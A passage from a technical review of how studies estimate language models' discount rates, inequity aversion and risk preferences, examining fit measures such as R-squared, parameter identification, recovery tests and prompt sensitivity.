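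The rate falls faster than hyperbolic discounting predicts. A hyperbolic curve that matches 12.7 per cent at one month gives 12.0 per cent at one year and 9.9 per cent at five years. A present-bias model fits much better. With a steady rate of 5.1 per cent and a one-off penalty of 0.6 per cent (b = 0.994), it predicts rates of 12.7, 6.4, 5.8 and 5.3 per cent.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be allowing for the trouble of arranging a later payment. A fixed cost of 63 cents would produce almost the same choices as the proportional penalty when the immediate sum is $100. Repeating the questions with $10,000 would distinguish the two explanations, because a 63-cent cost would hardly matter while the proportional penalty would grow to $63.

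Other choices by GPT-4o seem to fit hyperbolic discounting better. When it chose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later, its indifference points lay close to a hyperbolic curve but not to an exponential one. However, neither curve allows for the sudden initial drop in value that present bias would produce. A present-biased chooser's points would also tend to lie closer to the hyperbolic curve, so this comparison can't rule out present bias.

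### Choices that no discount rate describes

In Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, the fitted choices of one model had the wrong slope. They modelled the log odds of waiting as

c₀ + c₁d + c₂q

where d is the delay and q is the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. The model is indifferent when this expression is zero, so the premium it needs is −(c₀ + c₁d)/c₂. For a hyperbolic chooser who could be paid immediately, the required premium is simply kd, a straight line that rises from zero.

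For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the required premium fell as the delay grew, which no positive discount rate can produce. The premium for Qwen3-8B rose with the delay, as expected, though the model discounted little over short horizons. Qwen3-4B's answers to the questionnaire had nevertheless yielded a k of 0.0025, and 89 per cent of them were consistent. Reasoning was off in that test, so the two results may describe different behaviour, but a plausible k from one set of questions doesn't guarantee sensible discounting on another.

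Some models also choose payments that will arrive after a stated deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and told them to choose the option that would bring the greatest benefit by a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, a later version of Qwen3-4B picked the ten-year payment about half the time. The accuracy of frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI was mostly between 95 and 100 per cent.

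### Patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues tried to infer patience without asking about delayed payments, using John McCall's 1970 model of job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer, drawn from a known distribution of wages. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or reject it, collect the benefit and wait for the next one. A patient worker holds out for a better wage.

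The lowest wage the worker should accept, the reservation wage w*, satisfies

w* = benefit + δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

where δ is now a daily discount factor and the last term is the average amount by which an offer exceeds w*. Suppose the benefit is $50 and each offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. A worker who is just willing to accept $100 has a w* of 100, and the average excess is $50. The equation becomes 50 = 50δ/(1 − δ), so δ is 0.5. A more patient worker would reject the $100.

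Cook and colleagues varied the wage offer, looked for the lowest wage each model would accept (its reservation wage), and solved for δ. This often failed. Gemma 3 had a clear reservation wage in 1,080 experiments, of which 874 gave a value of δ. Phi 4 Reasoning had one in 758 experiments, of which 324 gave a value. Almost none of the results for Mistral's 7B model could be explained by any δ. One common reason for failure was that the reservation wage was below the benefit, so the model would accept a permanent cut in income.

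Where estimates were possible, the average δ was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Taken literally, even a δ of 0.8 per day makes $1,000 in 30 days worth little more than $1 today. By comparison, an interest rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a daily δ of 0.9999. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised δ by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

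These numbers probably reflect how well the models solved the problem more than how patient they are. The models' instructions in the job-search task were to maximise lifetime income, so their only reason to discount was a stated daily chance of dying. A higher chance of dying should lower the reservation wage, because it leaves less time to benefit from a better offer. It had no significant effect in seven of the eight models, and it raised the reservation wage in OLMo 2. Many models also recognised McCall's problem, so some of their answers may reflect what they had learned about its solution.

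### Whose discount rate it is

A language model never receives the money it chooses, which is a good reason to doubt that it has its own discount rate. Cook and colleagues write that language models don't want anything. In EconEvals the money explicitly belongs to a user, and the models give reasons that concern that user. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, it mentioned unexpected expenses and the risks that the payer would default or the user would forget to claim the money. GPT-5's implied rate stayed between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent at all four delays, so it seems to have compared the payments with ordinary investment returns. The models can also use a different rate on request. When Fish and colleagues specified the user's interest rate, each of the 15 models they tested made the matching choice at least 94 per cent of the time on average.

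The prompt in the main experiment was the same for every model and did not specify a discount rate, so the user's instructions can't explain why GPT-5 mini's choices implied a rate of 3.8 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied 11.3 per cent. The difference comes from the models, and it affects anyone who delegates a decision without stating a rate. Economists define a discount rate by the choices it explains, so a stable default counts as one even if the chooser never spends the money.

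Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed this kind of choice by altering a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity of the later Qwen3-4B version for long-term and short-term answers, then added the average difference between the two while the model was running. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. But the intervention could be changing the advice the model gives just as easily as a preference of its own.

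Changing who receives the money would help separate the two readings. Mikaelson and colleagues did this for risk, and Kimi K3 became more cautious when it chose for a human. A model's discount rate might change with a user's debts or age but stay the same when the prompt says only that the money is the model's own. In that case, its answers to users would be tailored advice, and the constant rate would be its default.

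## Aversion to unequal outcomes

Attitudes to risk and delay concern only what the chooser receives. Inequity aversion also depends on what someone else receives. It takes two parameters to describe, because having less than another person may bother a chooser more or less than having more. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put both into one utility function in 1999. If the chooser gets x and one other person gets y,

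U = x − E max(y − x, 0) − G max(x − y, 0)

Here E is the dislike of having less than the other person, which economists call envy, and G is the dislike of having more, which they call guilt. Fehr and Schmidt write α for envy and β for guilt. Take a chooser with an E of 0.5 and a G of 0.3. Getting $8 when the other person gets $2 is worth 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2 to this chooser. Getting $2 when the other person gets $8 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the chooser would rather both got nothing.

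Guilt also determines how much a chooser who is ahead would pay to give the other person one more dollar. The most it would pay is G/(1 − G) dollars, which is 43 cents when G is 0.3 and one dollar when G is 0.5. If G were above 1, the chooser would throw away its own money just to narrow its lead. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values and assumed that envy is at least as strong as guilt.

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

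In the ultimatum game, the responder's decision measures envy directly. If the proposer offers s out of a pot P, and s is less than half, accepting is worth s − E(P − 2s) and refusing is worth zero. A responder who is indifferent therefore has

E = s / (P − 2s)

With a $10 pot, a responder who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $1 offer has an E of 0.125. The value is 0.33 for indifference at $2, 0.75 at $3, and 2 at $4. The formula gives no value at $5, because an equal split leaves nothing to envy and a responder should accept it whatever their E.

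The proposer's offer is harder to interpret because an equal offer may come from guilt or from fear of rejection. Suppose responders always accept $5 but accept $3 only 60 per cent of the time. A completely selfish proposer expects $5 from offering half and $4.20 from offering $3, so it offers half. A proposer with G above 0.5 also offers half, whatever it expects responders to do.

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) found this problem among 61 people who played for a £20 pot. Given how the responders behaved, offering £6 to £9 would have earned proposers between £9.00 and £9.60 on average, less than the £10 from an equal split. If the proposers had known this, all of them should have offered half, however much guilt they felt. The study also measured each person's guilt in a separate task. Of those with a G above 0.5, 55 per cent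 offered half, compared with 42 per cent of those below, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The jump in the dictator game

In the dictator game the other player has no veto, so fear of rejection should not matter. Let the pot be 1 and the offer p. For offers up to half,

U = 1 − p − G(1 − 2p) = (1 − G) + (2G − 1)p

This is a straight line in p. It slopes down if G is below 0.5, so the best offer is zero, and up if G is above 0.5, so the best offer is half. No offer in between is the unique best choice. For offers above half, utility is 1 − p − E(2p − 1), which falls as p rises for any E of zero or more. If a dictator always chose the best option, we could therefore learn only whether its guilt was above or below 0.5, and nothing about its envy.

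Any further information has to come from choices that are not the best available. Under the softmax choice rule, with scale parameter κ and offers in tenths of the pot, the odds of offering half are

ln[P(0.5)/P(0.4)] = 0.1κ(2G − 1)

ln[P(0.5)/P(0.6)] = 0.1κ(1 + 2E)

The first equation uses offers below half to measure guilt. The second uses offers above half to measure envy, and such offers are rare. Each further tenth away from half changes the log odds by the same amount again, so the data contain only these two rates of decline. But there are three unknowns. The following sets of parameters give every offer exactly the same probability:

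| Scale κ | Guilt G | Envy E |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

More data would not help, because while the dictator gives away less than half, each dollar given costs it $1 and closes the gap by $2. The two effects therefore always change in the same proportion, as in the two proportional portfolio menus in the earlier example. A different kind of menu again solves the problem. In Horton's choice, the chooser receives 400 either way, and the other person receives either 400 or 750. Picking the equal split therefore implies positive envy, while GPT-3's choice of the larger total implies negative envy.

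### A formula taken from another task

Blanco and colleagues designed a modified dictator game to measure guilt. Each person made 21 choices between keeping the whole £20, which left the other player with nothing, and an equal outcome that paid both players the same amount, from £0 to £20 each. Someone who is indifferent when the equal outcome pays each player £m has 20 − 20G = m, so

G = 1 − m/20

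A person who switches at £7 each gives up £13 for equality and has a G of 0.65. A lower switching point means stronger guilt. This task can also separate guilt from noise, since G determines where a chooser switches and κ determines how abruptly.

Ross and colleagues took their formulas from this study and, like it, estimated envy from responders' choices in the ultimatum game. For guilt they give the formula 1 − s/P, but set s/P to the average share that a model offered as the proposer. A low m in the original task means a large sacrifice, whereas a low offer means a small one, so the substitution reverses the scale and gives models that offer less a higher guilt estimate.

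| Model | Average offer | Guilt by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT 4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT 4 | 46% | 0.54 |

The most generous model gets the lowest guilt parameter, G, and a model that offered nothing would get a G of 1. Ross and colleagues conclude that language models have higher guilt parameters than people, using Fehr and Schmidt's distribution for people, which has an average G of 0.315. But the printed formula gives any proposer that offers less than about 68 per cent of the pot a G above that average, so the higher values can't be attributed to the models.

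The offers are close to half, which is consistent with strong guilt, fear of rejection or a habit of splitting equally. GPT 4's shortfall from half may mean little, because the rules allowed only whole-dollar offers from pots of $2 to $10, and a proposer that always offered half, rounded down, would average 46 per cent. Average offers above half, like those of GPT 3.5 Turbo, don't fit the Fehr–Schmidt function if the proposer expects an equal split to be accepted.

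The envy result is more credible. Ross and colleagues found that most models accepted lower offers than people do, which implies less envy. Their method, if anything, overstates envy, because it uses the smallest offer a model usually accepts. A model that refuses $2 of $10 and accepts $3 has an E between 0.33 and 0.75, and the formula returns 0.75. Llama 2 13B was the exception and refused every offer. Ross and colleagues describe its envy parameter as extremely large, but envy can't make a responder refuse an equal split, so something else must explain its refusals.

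### Estimates from dictator offers

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to dictator-game offers by maximum likelihood. They reversed Fehr and Schmidt's lettering, so their α is guilt (aversion to having more than the other player) and their β is envy (aversion to having less). Their table reports natural logarithms of the estimates, so an α of 0.84 means a guilt parameter of 2.32.

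For comparison, they give human values of −0.86 for ln α and −0.71 for ln β, and cite Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), whose *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. That meta-analysis uses the original lettering, in which α is envy and β is guilt. The −0.86 is the logarithm of its average envy, 0.425, and should therefore be compared with the models' β. Its average guilt is 0.291, whose logarithm is −1.23. The −0.71 given for ln β corresponds to 0.49, which is neither average.

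The next table shows the estimates in natural units. The last column shows the guilt parameter that would fit the same offers equally well if the model had no envy. It is calculated from the two equations above.

| Chooser | Guilt | Envy | Guilt if envy is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
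| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |
| People (meta-analysis) | 0.29 | 0.43 | – |

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model here except Llama 4 Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people typically are. Using the correct human figure for guilt appears to strengthen that conclusion, since the other eight models' estimates are five to thirteen times as high. But all eight estimates are also above 1, while no human estimate in the meta-analysis is above 0.80. Taken literally, an estimate above 1 means that a model would choose for both players to get nothing over keeping the whole pot itself.

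The likely reason is that dictator offers can't determine κ. The fitted values of κ are between 2.7 and 4.0 for all nine models, but a higher κ would fit each model's offers just as well if combined with a lower envy parameter and a guilt parameter closer to 0.5. The bootstrap may not show this, because if the search for the best parameters starts from the same place for every resample, it can stop at a similar point each time and produce a small standard error. Most of the standard errors are small, though for Llama 4 Scout they are 0.88 for log guilt and 0.47 for log envy.

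The offers do support a weaker claim about guilt. For the eight models whose offers cluster around half, G must be above 0.5 under any value of κ, and the human average is well below that. The same offers are consistent with zero or negative envy, so they don't support the claim about envy. About a quarter of the human envy estimates in the meta-analysis are also zero or negative. The only direct evidence on envy comes from older models that Ross and colleagues studied as responders, and it suggests less envy than in people.

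The utility function itself describes Llama 4 Maverick's choices poorly. Cook and colleagues report that the Llama 4 models tend to alternate between offers near zero and offers near half the pot, partly because of how the prompt describes the model's role. The fitted function can't have two peaks, and with Maverick's parameters it predicts that about a third of offers will be 20 or 30 per cent of the pot. Maverick's guilt parameter therefore probably averages over two different kinds of answer.

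### Whether the models were playing the dictator game

The estimates also assume that the model expects the other player to accept any offer. In this version of the game the other player can refuse, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot and so loses nothing from a refusal. Some models' explanations seem to overlook this. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by saying that offers of 40 to 50 per cent are commonly accepted. Gemma 3 explained an offer near zero as a bet that the other player would take something rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game. If a model offers more to avoid a refusal, the fitted guilt parameter includes that effect.

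Cook and colleagues also ran a check called the pie game. One player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take, so even a selfish player should divide it equally. Nearly all the models did. Gemma 3 offered about half in this game and nothing in the dictator game, so it was responding to the rules. OLMo 2 has the highest guilt estimate in the table, but it offered about half in both games, so its equal splits may be a habit that has little to do with guilt.

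### Which people to compare with

The human averages depend on the task and the estimator. In individual decisions such as the dictator game, Nunnari and Pozzi found average guilt of 0.24 and average envy of 0.20, before weighting the estimates by precision. In strategic games such as the ultimatum game, the figures were 0.07 and 0.54. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), an updated version with 289 estimates, raised the overall averages to 0.331 for guilt and 0.467 for envy. For the 61 people studied by Blanco and colleagues, separate estimates for each person averaged 0.47 for guilt and 1.18 for envy, but a single maximum-likelihood fit to the whole group gave 0.38 and 0.91. All of these guilt figures are below 0.5, so the choice between them doesn't affect the comparison with the eight models.

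But comparing a model with an average person is misleading because people differ widely. Of those 61 subjects, 56 per cent had a guilt parameter of at least 0.5. A model that always gives half is therefore more averse than the average person to having more than others, but it is not unusual among individuals. It is harder to find people who match a model that always gives nothing. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from the wider evidence that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference rather than being purely self-interested.

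Even so, Gemma 3 may not be purely self-interested. Cook and colleagues could not estimate its guilt parameter, G, because it always offered zero, which implies only that G is below 0.5. The average human G is 0.29, and a dictator with that value and no noise would also give nothing.

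## What R-squared says about a fitted model

An estimator returns a number even when its formula is wrong, so researchers usually also report how well the formula fits, most often with R-squared (R²). A high R² can come from a good formula, but also from heavy averaging or a favourable choice of menus.

### What each measure is computed on

R² compares a formula's errors with the variation in the data:

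R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

The chooser from the earlier example values $1,000 at $800 when it arrives in 12 months and at $700 when it arrives in 24. The best-fitting hyperbolic curve misses these points by about $16 and $11. The squared errors sum to about 375, and the squared deviations from the mean of $750 sum to 5,000, so R² is about 0.925 even though no single discount rate fits both points exactly. The mean absolute error, the average size of a miss, is about $13.50, which is easier to judge because it is in dollars.

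For single choices, researchers usually compare likelihoods instead. McFadden's pseudo-R² is

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀

where L is the probability of all the observed answers under the fitted model, and L₀ is their probability under a baseline that ignores the options, such as a coin toss.

Held-out accuracy is the share of choices excluded from fitting that the fitted model predicts correctly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used it for 23 language models that compared 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They gave each outcome its own average utility and variance, or about 1,000 parameters per language model. A formula that flexible can fit many comparisons by chance, so only its accuracy on held-out comparisons is informative. This accuracy rose with the scale of the language model. However, a utility function that predicts choices well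 may still fail to predict how much effort a model puts into a task.

| Measure | Computed on | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Indifference points from repeated answers | Ross and colleagues |
| R² | Logit gaps | Buchanan and Foster, open-weight models |
| Pseudo-R² | Single choices | Buchanan and Foster, proprietary models |
| Held-out accuracy | The more frequent choice in each pair | Mazeika and colleagues |
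| Mean absolute error | Discount curves built from indifference points | Mazeika and colleagues |

### A perfect formula with a poor score

Suppose a language model picks option A 60 per cent of the time on half of the menus and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, and a researcher's formula predicts exactly those probabilities. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the single answers is 0.25 and the variance of the predicted probabilities is 0.1² = 0.01, so R² is 0.04. If the researcher first averages 100 answers per menu, the variance of the sampling noise falls to 0.24/100 = 0.0024 and R² rises to 0.01/0.0124 = 0.81, even though the formula and the language model are the same.

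The pseudo-R² is just as low, at 0.03, because the average log-likelihood of an answer is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673 under the correct formula and ln 0.5 = −0.693 under a coin toss. The next table repeats the calculation for more decisive choosers, again using the correct formula for each.

| Split on each menu | Pseudo-R² | R², single answers | R², averages of 100 | Accuracy, single answers |
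|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 75:25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 75% |
| 90:10 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 99:1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 99% |

R² on logit gaps would be 1 in every row, because logits contain no sampling noise. Accuracy would also be 100 per cent in every row if the researcher scored the formula against the more frequent answer on each menu. Mazeika and colleagues scored accuracy this way, converting each pair's choice probabilities to a single winner. This removes the penalty for indecisive choices, but it also ignores strength of preference, so a formula that predicts 51 per cent for a choice the model makes 99 per cent of the time counts as correct.

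High accuracy can also leave a parameter poorly measured, as with loss aversion in the study by Marks and Vollberg.

Buchanan and Foster report R² and pseudo-R² in one column. The seven open-weight models have R² values between 0.89 and 0.98, and the five proprietary models have pseudo-R² values between 0.43 and 0.89. These are different measures, so the lower values don't show that the quadratic utility function describes the proprietary models less well. Pseudo-R² is also higher for a more decisive model, even if the function describes both models equally well. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the highest scale parameter, which measures decisiveness (κ = 1.04), and the highest pseudo-R², while Claude 4.6 Sonnet has the lowest of both (0.28 and 0.43).

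A researcher can correct for this by calculating the pseudo-R² that the fitted model would have if it were exactly right. With a coin toss as the baseline, this ceiling is

1 − average of [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] / ln 2

where p is the fitted probability of choosing A on each menu. A pseudo-R² of 0.43 is a good result if the ceiling is 0.45 and a bad one if it is 0.80. Buchanan and Foster give neither the ceiling nor the version of pseudo-R² they used.

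### The effect of the menus

Buchanan and Foster estimated each open-weight model on two sets of menus from the same grid of portfolios, one D-optimal and one drawn at random. The risk-aversion coefficient β changed little (see the section on elicitation), but R² fell sharply in every model.

| Model | R², D-optimal | R², random | Change in β | Change in κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.94 | 0.63 | −10% | +38% |
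| Qwen 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 | +1% | +47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.69 | +5% | +37% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.48 | −12% | +32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.65 | +2% | +35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.71 | +5% | +7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.61 | +6% | +25% |

Anyone who judged the Qwen 3 14B estimates by R² would trust the first and doubt the second, although the two values of β nearly agree. R² is the explained variance divided by the sum of the explained and the residual variance. With the residual variance set to 1, the two figures for that model are

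D-optimal menus: 14.6 / (14.6 + 1) = 0.94

Random menus: 1.7 / (1.7 + 1) = 0.63

If the errors were equally large on both sets, the fall in R-squared would mean only that the fitted logit gaps were about a third as large on the random menus, since √(1.7/14.6) is 0.34. Such a fall is expected because the D-optimal procedure selects pairs with large differences in return and risk. R-squared would also fall in a study of people if the experimenter offered more similar options.

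But the errors were larger on the random pairs than on the D-optimal menus. Both sets excluded dominated pairs. With that exclusion, the largest possible difference in utility for Qwen 3 14B is about 15, between returns of 2 and 18 per cent at the same standard deviation. With κ at 0.632, the explained variance on the D-optimal menus is at most (0.632 × 15)², or about 90, so with an R² of 0.94 the residual variance is at most about 6. Random pairs have an average squared utility difference of roughly 27. With κ at 0.873, the explained variance in their logit gaps is about 20, and with an R² of 0.63 the residual variance is about 8 to 12, depending on how R² was calculated.

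The typical error on a random menu is therefore around 3 logits, which is enough to turn a predicted even split into a 95:5 split. None of this error is sampling noise, so it must reflect departures from the assumed structural model.

One likely departure is that the logit gap grows less than in proportion to the difference in utility. This would explain why κ rose in all seven models. A line from the origin to a distant point on a flattening curve is less steep than a line to a nearby point, so extreme menus give a lower κ. Flattening would affect β less, because β is the ratio of two slopes and similar reductions in both cancel out.

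The D-optimal menus, which estimate β most precisely under the quadratic function, are also poorly suited to testing that function. They tend to cluster at two extremes, where one portfolio offers either much more return for a little more risk or much more risk for a little more return. Two slopes can fit two clusters of points closely, however the logit gaps behave between them.

### Measured from the mean or from zero

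These R² values are also ambiguous because Buchanan and Foster fit a regression without an intercept after combining each menu with its mirrored menu. For such regressions, common statistical software measures the total variation from zero instead of from the mean (an uncentred R²), which can only raise the result. In the discounting example, the sum of squares from zero is 800² + 700² = 1,130,000, so R² rises from 0.925 to 0.9997 with the same curve and errors.

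Buchanan and Foster don't say whether their R² is centred or uncentred. The difference is probably much smaller for logit gaps, because some gaps are positive and others negative, so their mean is closer to zero. If the riskier portfolio always came first and the reported 0.63 for Qwen 3 14B is uncentred, the centred figure would be about 0.55. If the order was balanced, the two would be almost equal. The ambiguity therefore can't account for the fall from 0.94. Still, a study that reports R² from a regression without an intercept should state which version it uses.

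### High values from averaged data

Ross and colleagues report five R² values, all computed on indifference points. For prospect theory, with five parameters fitted to 56 gambles, R² was 0.99 for GPT 4 and 0.92 for GPT 4 Turbo. For hyperbolic discounting, with one parameter, R² was 0.99 for GPT 4, 0.97 for GPT 4 Turbo and 0.57 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 100 answers in each setting, which removes most of the sampling noise. Their competence tests had already excluded the models with the most erratic answers.

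Even without those advantages, a high R² is easy to get for certainty equivalents, because they vary mainly with the size of the prize. A chooser with an α of 0.88 values an even chance of $100 at $45.50, and a risk-neutral formula predicts $50. Suppose the menus consist of even chances of various gains and equal losses, and the chooser has the same curvature for both. The certainty equivalents average zero, every error is the same fraction of the certainty equivalent, and

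R² = 1 − (4.50 / 45.50)² = 0.99

The risk-neutral formula has no fitted parameters and is wrong about every gamble, yet its R² is as high as that of the five-parameter fit for GPT 4, so the fit doesn't establish whether GPT 4 has the curvature of prospect theory or is just close to the expected value, which the prompt printed. Reporting the R² of the risk-neutral formula on the same data would have helped.

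By this standard, an R-squared of 0.92 for GPT 4 Turbo is a rather poor fit. Risk neutrality is a special case of prospect theory, so the risk-neutral formula can't fit GPT 4 Turbo's answers any better. GPT 4 Turbo's less reliable answers about losses may account for much of the poor fit.

The discounting values have a similar weakness. The 217 settings factor into 7 × 31, which suggests seven delays with 31 immediate sums each, so each curve was probably fitted to only seven points. If a chooser discounted hyperbolically, with a k of exactly 0.02 per month, and were observed without error at delays of 1, 6, 12, 60, 120, 300 and 600 months, an exponential curve fitted to those seven values would have an R² of 0.97. Yet that curve would give a value of about $32 for $1,000 in 25 years, while the chooser would value it at $143. GPT 4 Turbo's R² of 0.97 is therefore no evidence that its discounting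 is hyperbolic.

Gemini's R-squared of 0.57 is more informative. Each setting has 100 answers, so sampling noise can't explain much of the gap between 0.57 and 1, and Gemini's indifference points probably don't follow a hyperbola. A single k summarizes them badly. The conclusion that language models discount more steeply than people is based on only three models, including Gemini. Comparing Gemini's indifference point with the human one at each delay would test that conclusion without fitting a curve.

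### Rival formulas and new menus

R² has no natural threshold for a good fit, but a difference in fit between two formulas on the same data is easier to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's indifference points lay closer to a hyperbolic discount curve than to an exponential one. Across language models, the hyperbolic curve's advantage in mean absolute error tended to grow with model scale.

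The comparison is fair in one respect, since each function has one parameter and neither can fit better just by being more flexible. But it shows only which of the two functions fits better, and the main analysis left out the language models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve.

A model with more parameters will usually fit better on the data used to estimate it, so models with different numbers of parameters should be compared on new menus. Buchanan and Foster fitted only the quadratic function, but their two menu samples allow a rough test of how it would do on new menus. By the same approximate calculation as above (with R² measured from zero), the coefficients estimated for Qwen 3 14B on the D-optimal menus would have an R² of about 0.58 on the random ones. Coefficients fitted to the random menus themselves have an R² of 0.63, so the estimates transfer fairly well and most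 of the error comes from the quadratic function. A reader who saw only the 0.94 would expect far better predictions.

Researchers can also test a fitted model on a different kind of menu. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of a lottery from choices that involved it, then compared that estimate with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's separate outcomes. The mean absolute error between the two was smaller for larger language models. This test is harder to pass than predicting more choices of the same type, because a formula can fit one type of menu by accident. It still would not detect a dependence on wording, since R² can stay high while a rewording changes β.

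### Simulating answers from the fitted model

In a posterior predictive check, the researcher uses the fitted parameters to simulate many sets of answers to the same menus, then compares them with the real answers. The comparison should use a feature that the estimator did not already match. In the dictator game, for example, a utility function can match a model's average offer but miss two separate peaks in the individual offers, as noted earlier for Llama 4 Maverick.

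Helzner included predictive checks in his study of insurance claims and urn gambles, and reports that they raised no problems for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His extended model assumes that a chooser is equally sensitive to expected utility whether or not the probabilities are stated. He identifies a check of this assumption but did not carry it out. A researcher would simulate choices with and without stated probabilities and compare each kind with the real choices separately, since errors in opposite directions could cancel in the total.

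Buchanan and Foster's data nearly allow such a check. They included menus designed to give both portfolios the same utility, for which a correct function predicts a logit gap of zero. After correction for position, the absolute gap still averaged 1.8 across the seven open-weight models, equivalent to an 86:14 split. Part of this gap may come from the design, because all the models saw the same menus, and two portfolios with equal utility at one value of β have different utilities at another.

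### Recovering known parameters

Predictive checks test the formula, while a recovery test checks the estimator by generating choices from known parameters and comparing the estimates with those parameters. Helzner drew 50 sets of parameters, simulated choices from each, and fitted his model to the results. The 90 per cent intervals for sensitivity missed the true value in 5 of the 50 sets, which is the expected number. Estimates for the largest true sensitivities tended to be too low because the prior pulled them towards its centre.

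Fifty simulations are a coarse test, because 45 successes are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent. Helzner therefore also ran 999 simulations and checked where the true value ranked among draws from each posterior. If the procedure is correct, every rank is equally likely, and the ranks were consistent with this for all the parameters. But the test examined each parameter separately, and even the beliefs and utilities that the data could barely tell apart passed it, since intervals can have the correct coverage and still be wide.

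Recovery tests also help researchers decide how many choices to collect. In a further set of 100 simulations, doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in estimated sensitivity by 27 per cent. This is close to the 29 per cent expected if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices.

Tests on simulated choosers would have exposed several problems described in earlier sections, such as the reversed guilt scale in Ross and colleagues' printed formula and the dictator offers that fit a guilt parameter of 0.75 or 1.5 equally well. These tests cost almost nothing because they need no queries to a language model, but they can't show that a real language model behaves like the simulated choosers.

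### A language model with a known risk aversion

In the fine-tuning test described earlier, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β and then estimated it.

| Target β | Estimate | 95% interval from the printed standard error | Miss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 | 13% | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 | 1.3% | 0.994 |

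Both targets lie outside their intervals, but this does not show that the estimator is biased. Training may have left the model with a β slightly different from the target, so an estimate could be correct even though it misses the target. The researchers know only the β they were aiming for, not the true value, which they would know in a simulation. The standard errors are also a poor guide to how far an estimate is likely to fall from its target, because they measure how closely the menus determine the best-fitting β, not how accurately the training worked.

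The estimates of the scale parameter, κ, were close to their targets. In three training runs with a β of 0.0001 and targets of 1, 2 and 4, the estimates were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

The test also gives a benchmark for R². When the logit gaps come from a quadratic utility function, at least approximately, the function leaves less than 1 per cent of their variation unexplained. Before this training, it left 11 per cent unexplained in the same model on D-optimal menus and 29 per cent on random ones, so the original model's preferences were only roughly quadratic.

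Even an R² close to 1 measures fit only on the kind of menu used to compute it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the main training objective was to match the target gaps between two portfolios. For the target of 0.0001, R² reached 0.9997. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both, the model's odds between the original two changed considerably, scoring 0.36 on an index where 1 means no change. Buchanan and Foster raised the score to 0.95 by adding training terms that penalized such shifts, and R² barely changed.

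## How estimates change with the prompt

Prompt sensitivity is how much an estimate changes when the prompt changes but the payoffs, odds and delays stay the same.

When an estimate changes with the prompt, how much that counts against the estimate depends on what changed in the prompt. Swapping two options, relabelling them or writing "select" for "choose" gives a chooser no reason to answer differently, so any change in the estimate comes from the wording. Asking a model to advise a client rather than choose for itself may well give it a reason, because a good adviser goes by the client's tastes. An instruction to be cautious should change the answers, because a good assistant would follow it.

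### Order and labels

Suppose a model prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 0.8 logits, and also favours whichever option comes first by 1.4 logits. When X is option A, the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2. When the order is swapped and X is option B, the difference is −0.8 + 1.4 = 0.6. The model therefore usually answers A in both cases, choosing X in the first and Y in the second.

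Half the difference between the two gaps recovers the preference, and half their sum recovers the bias:

(2.2 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.8

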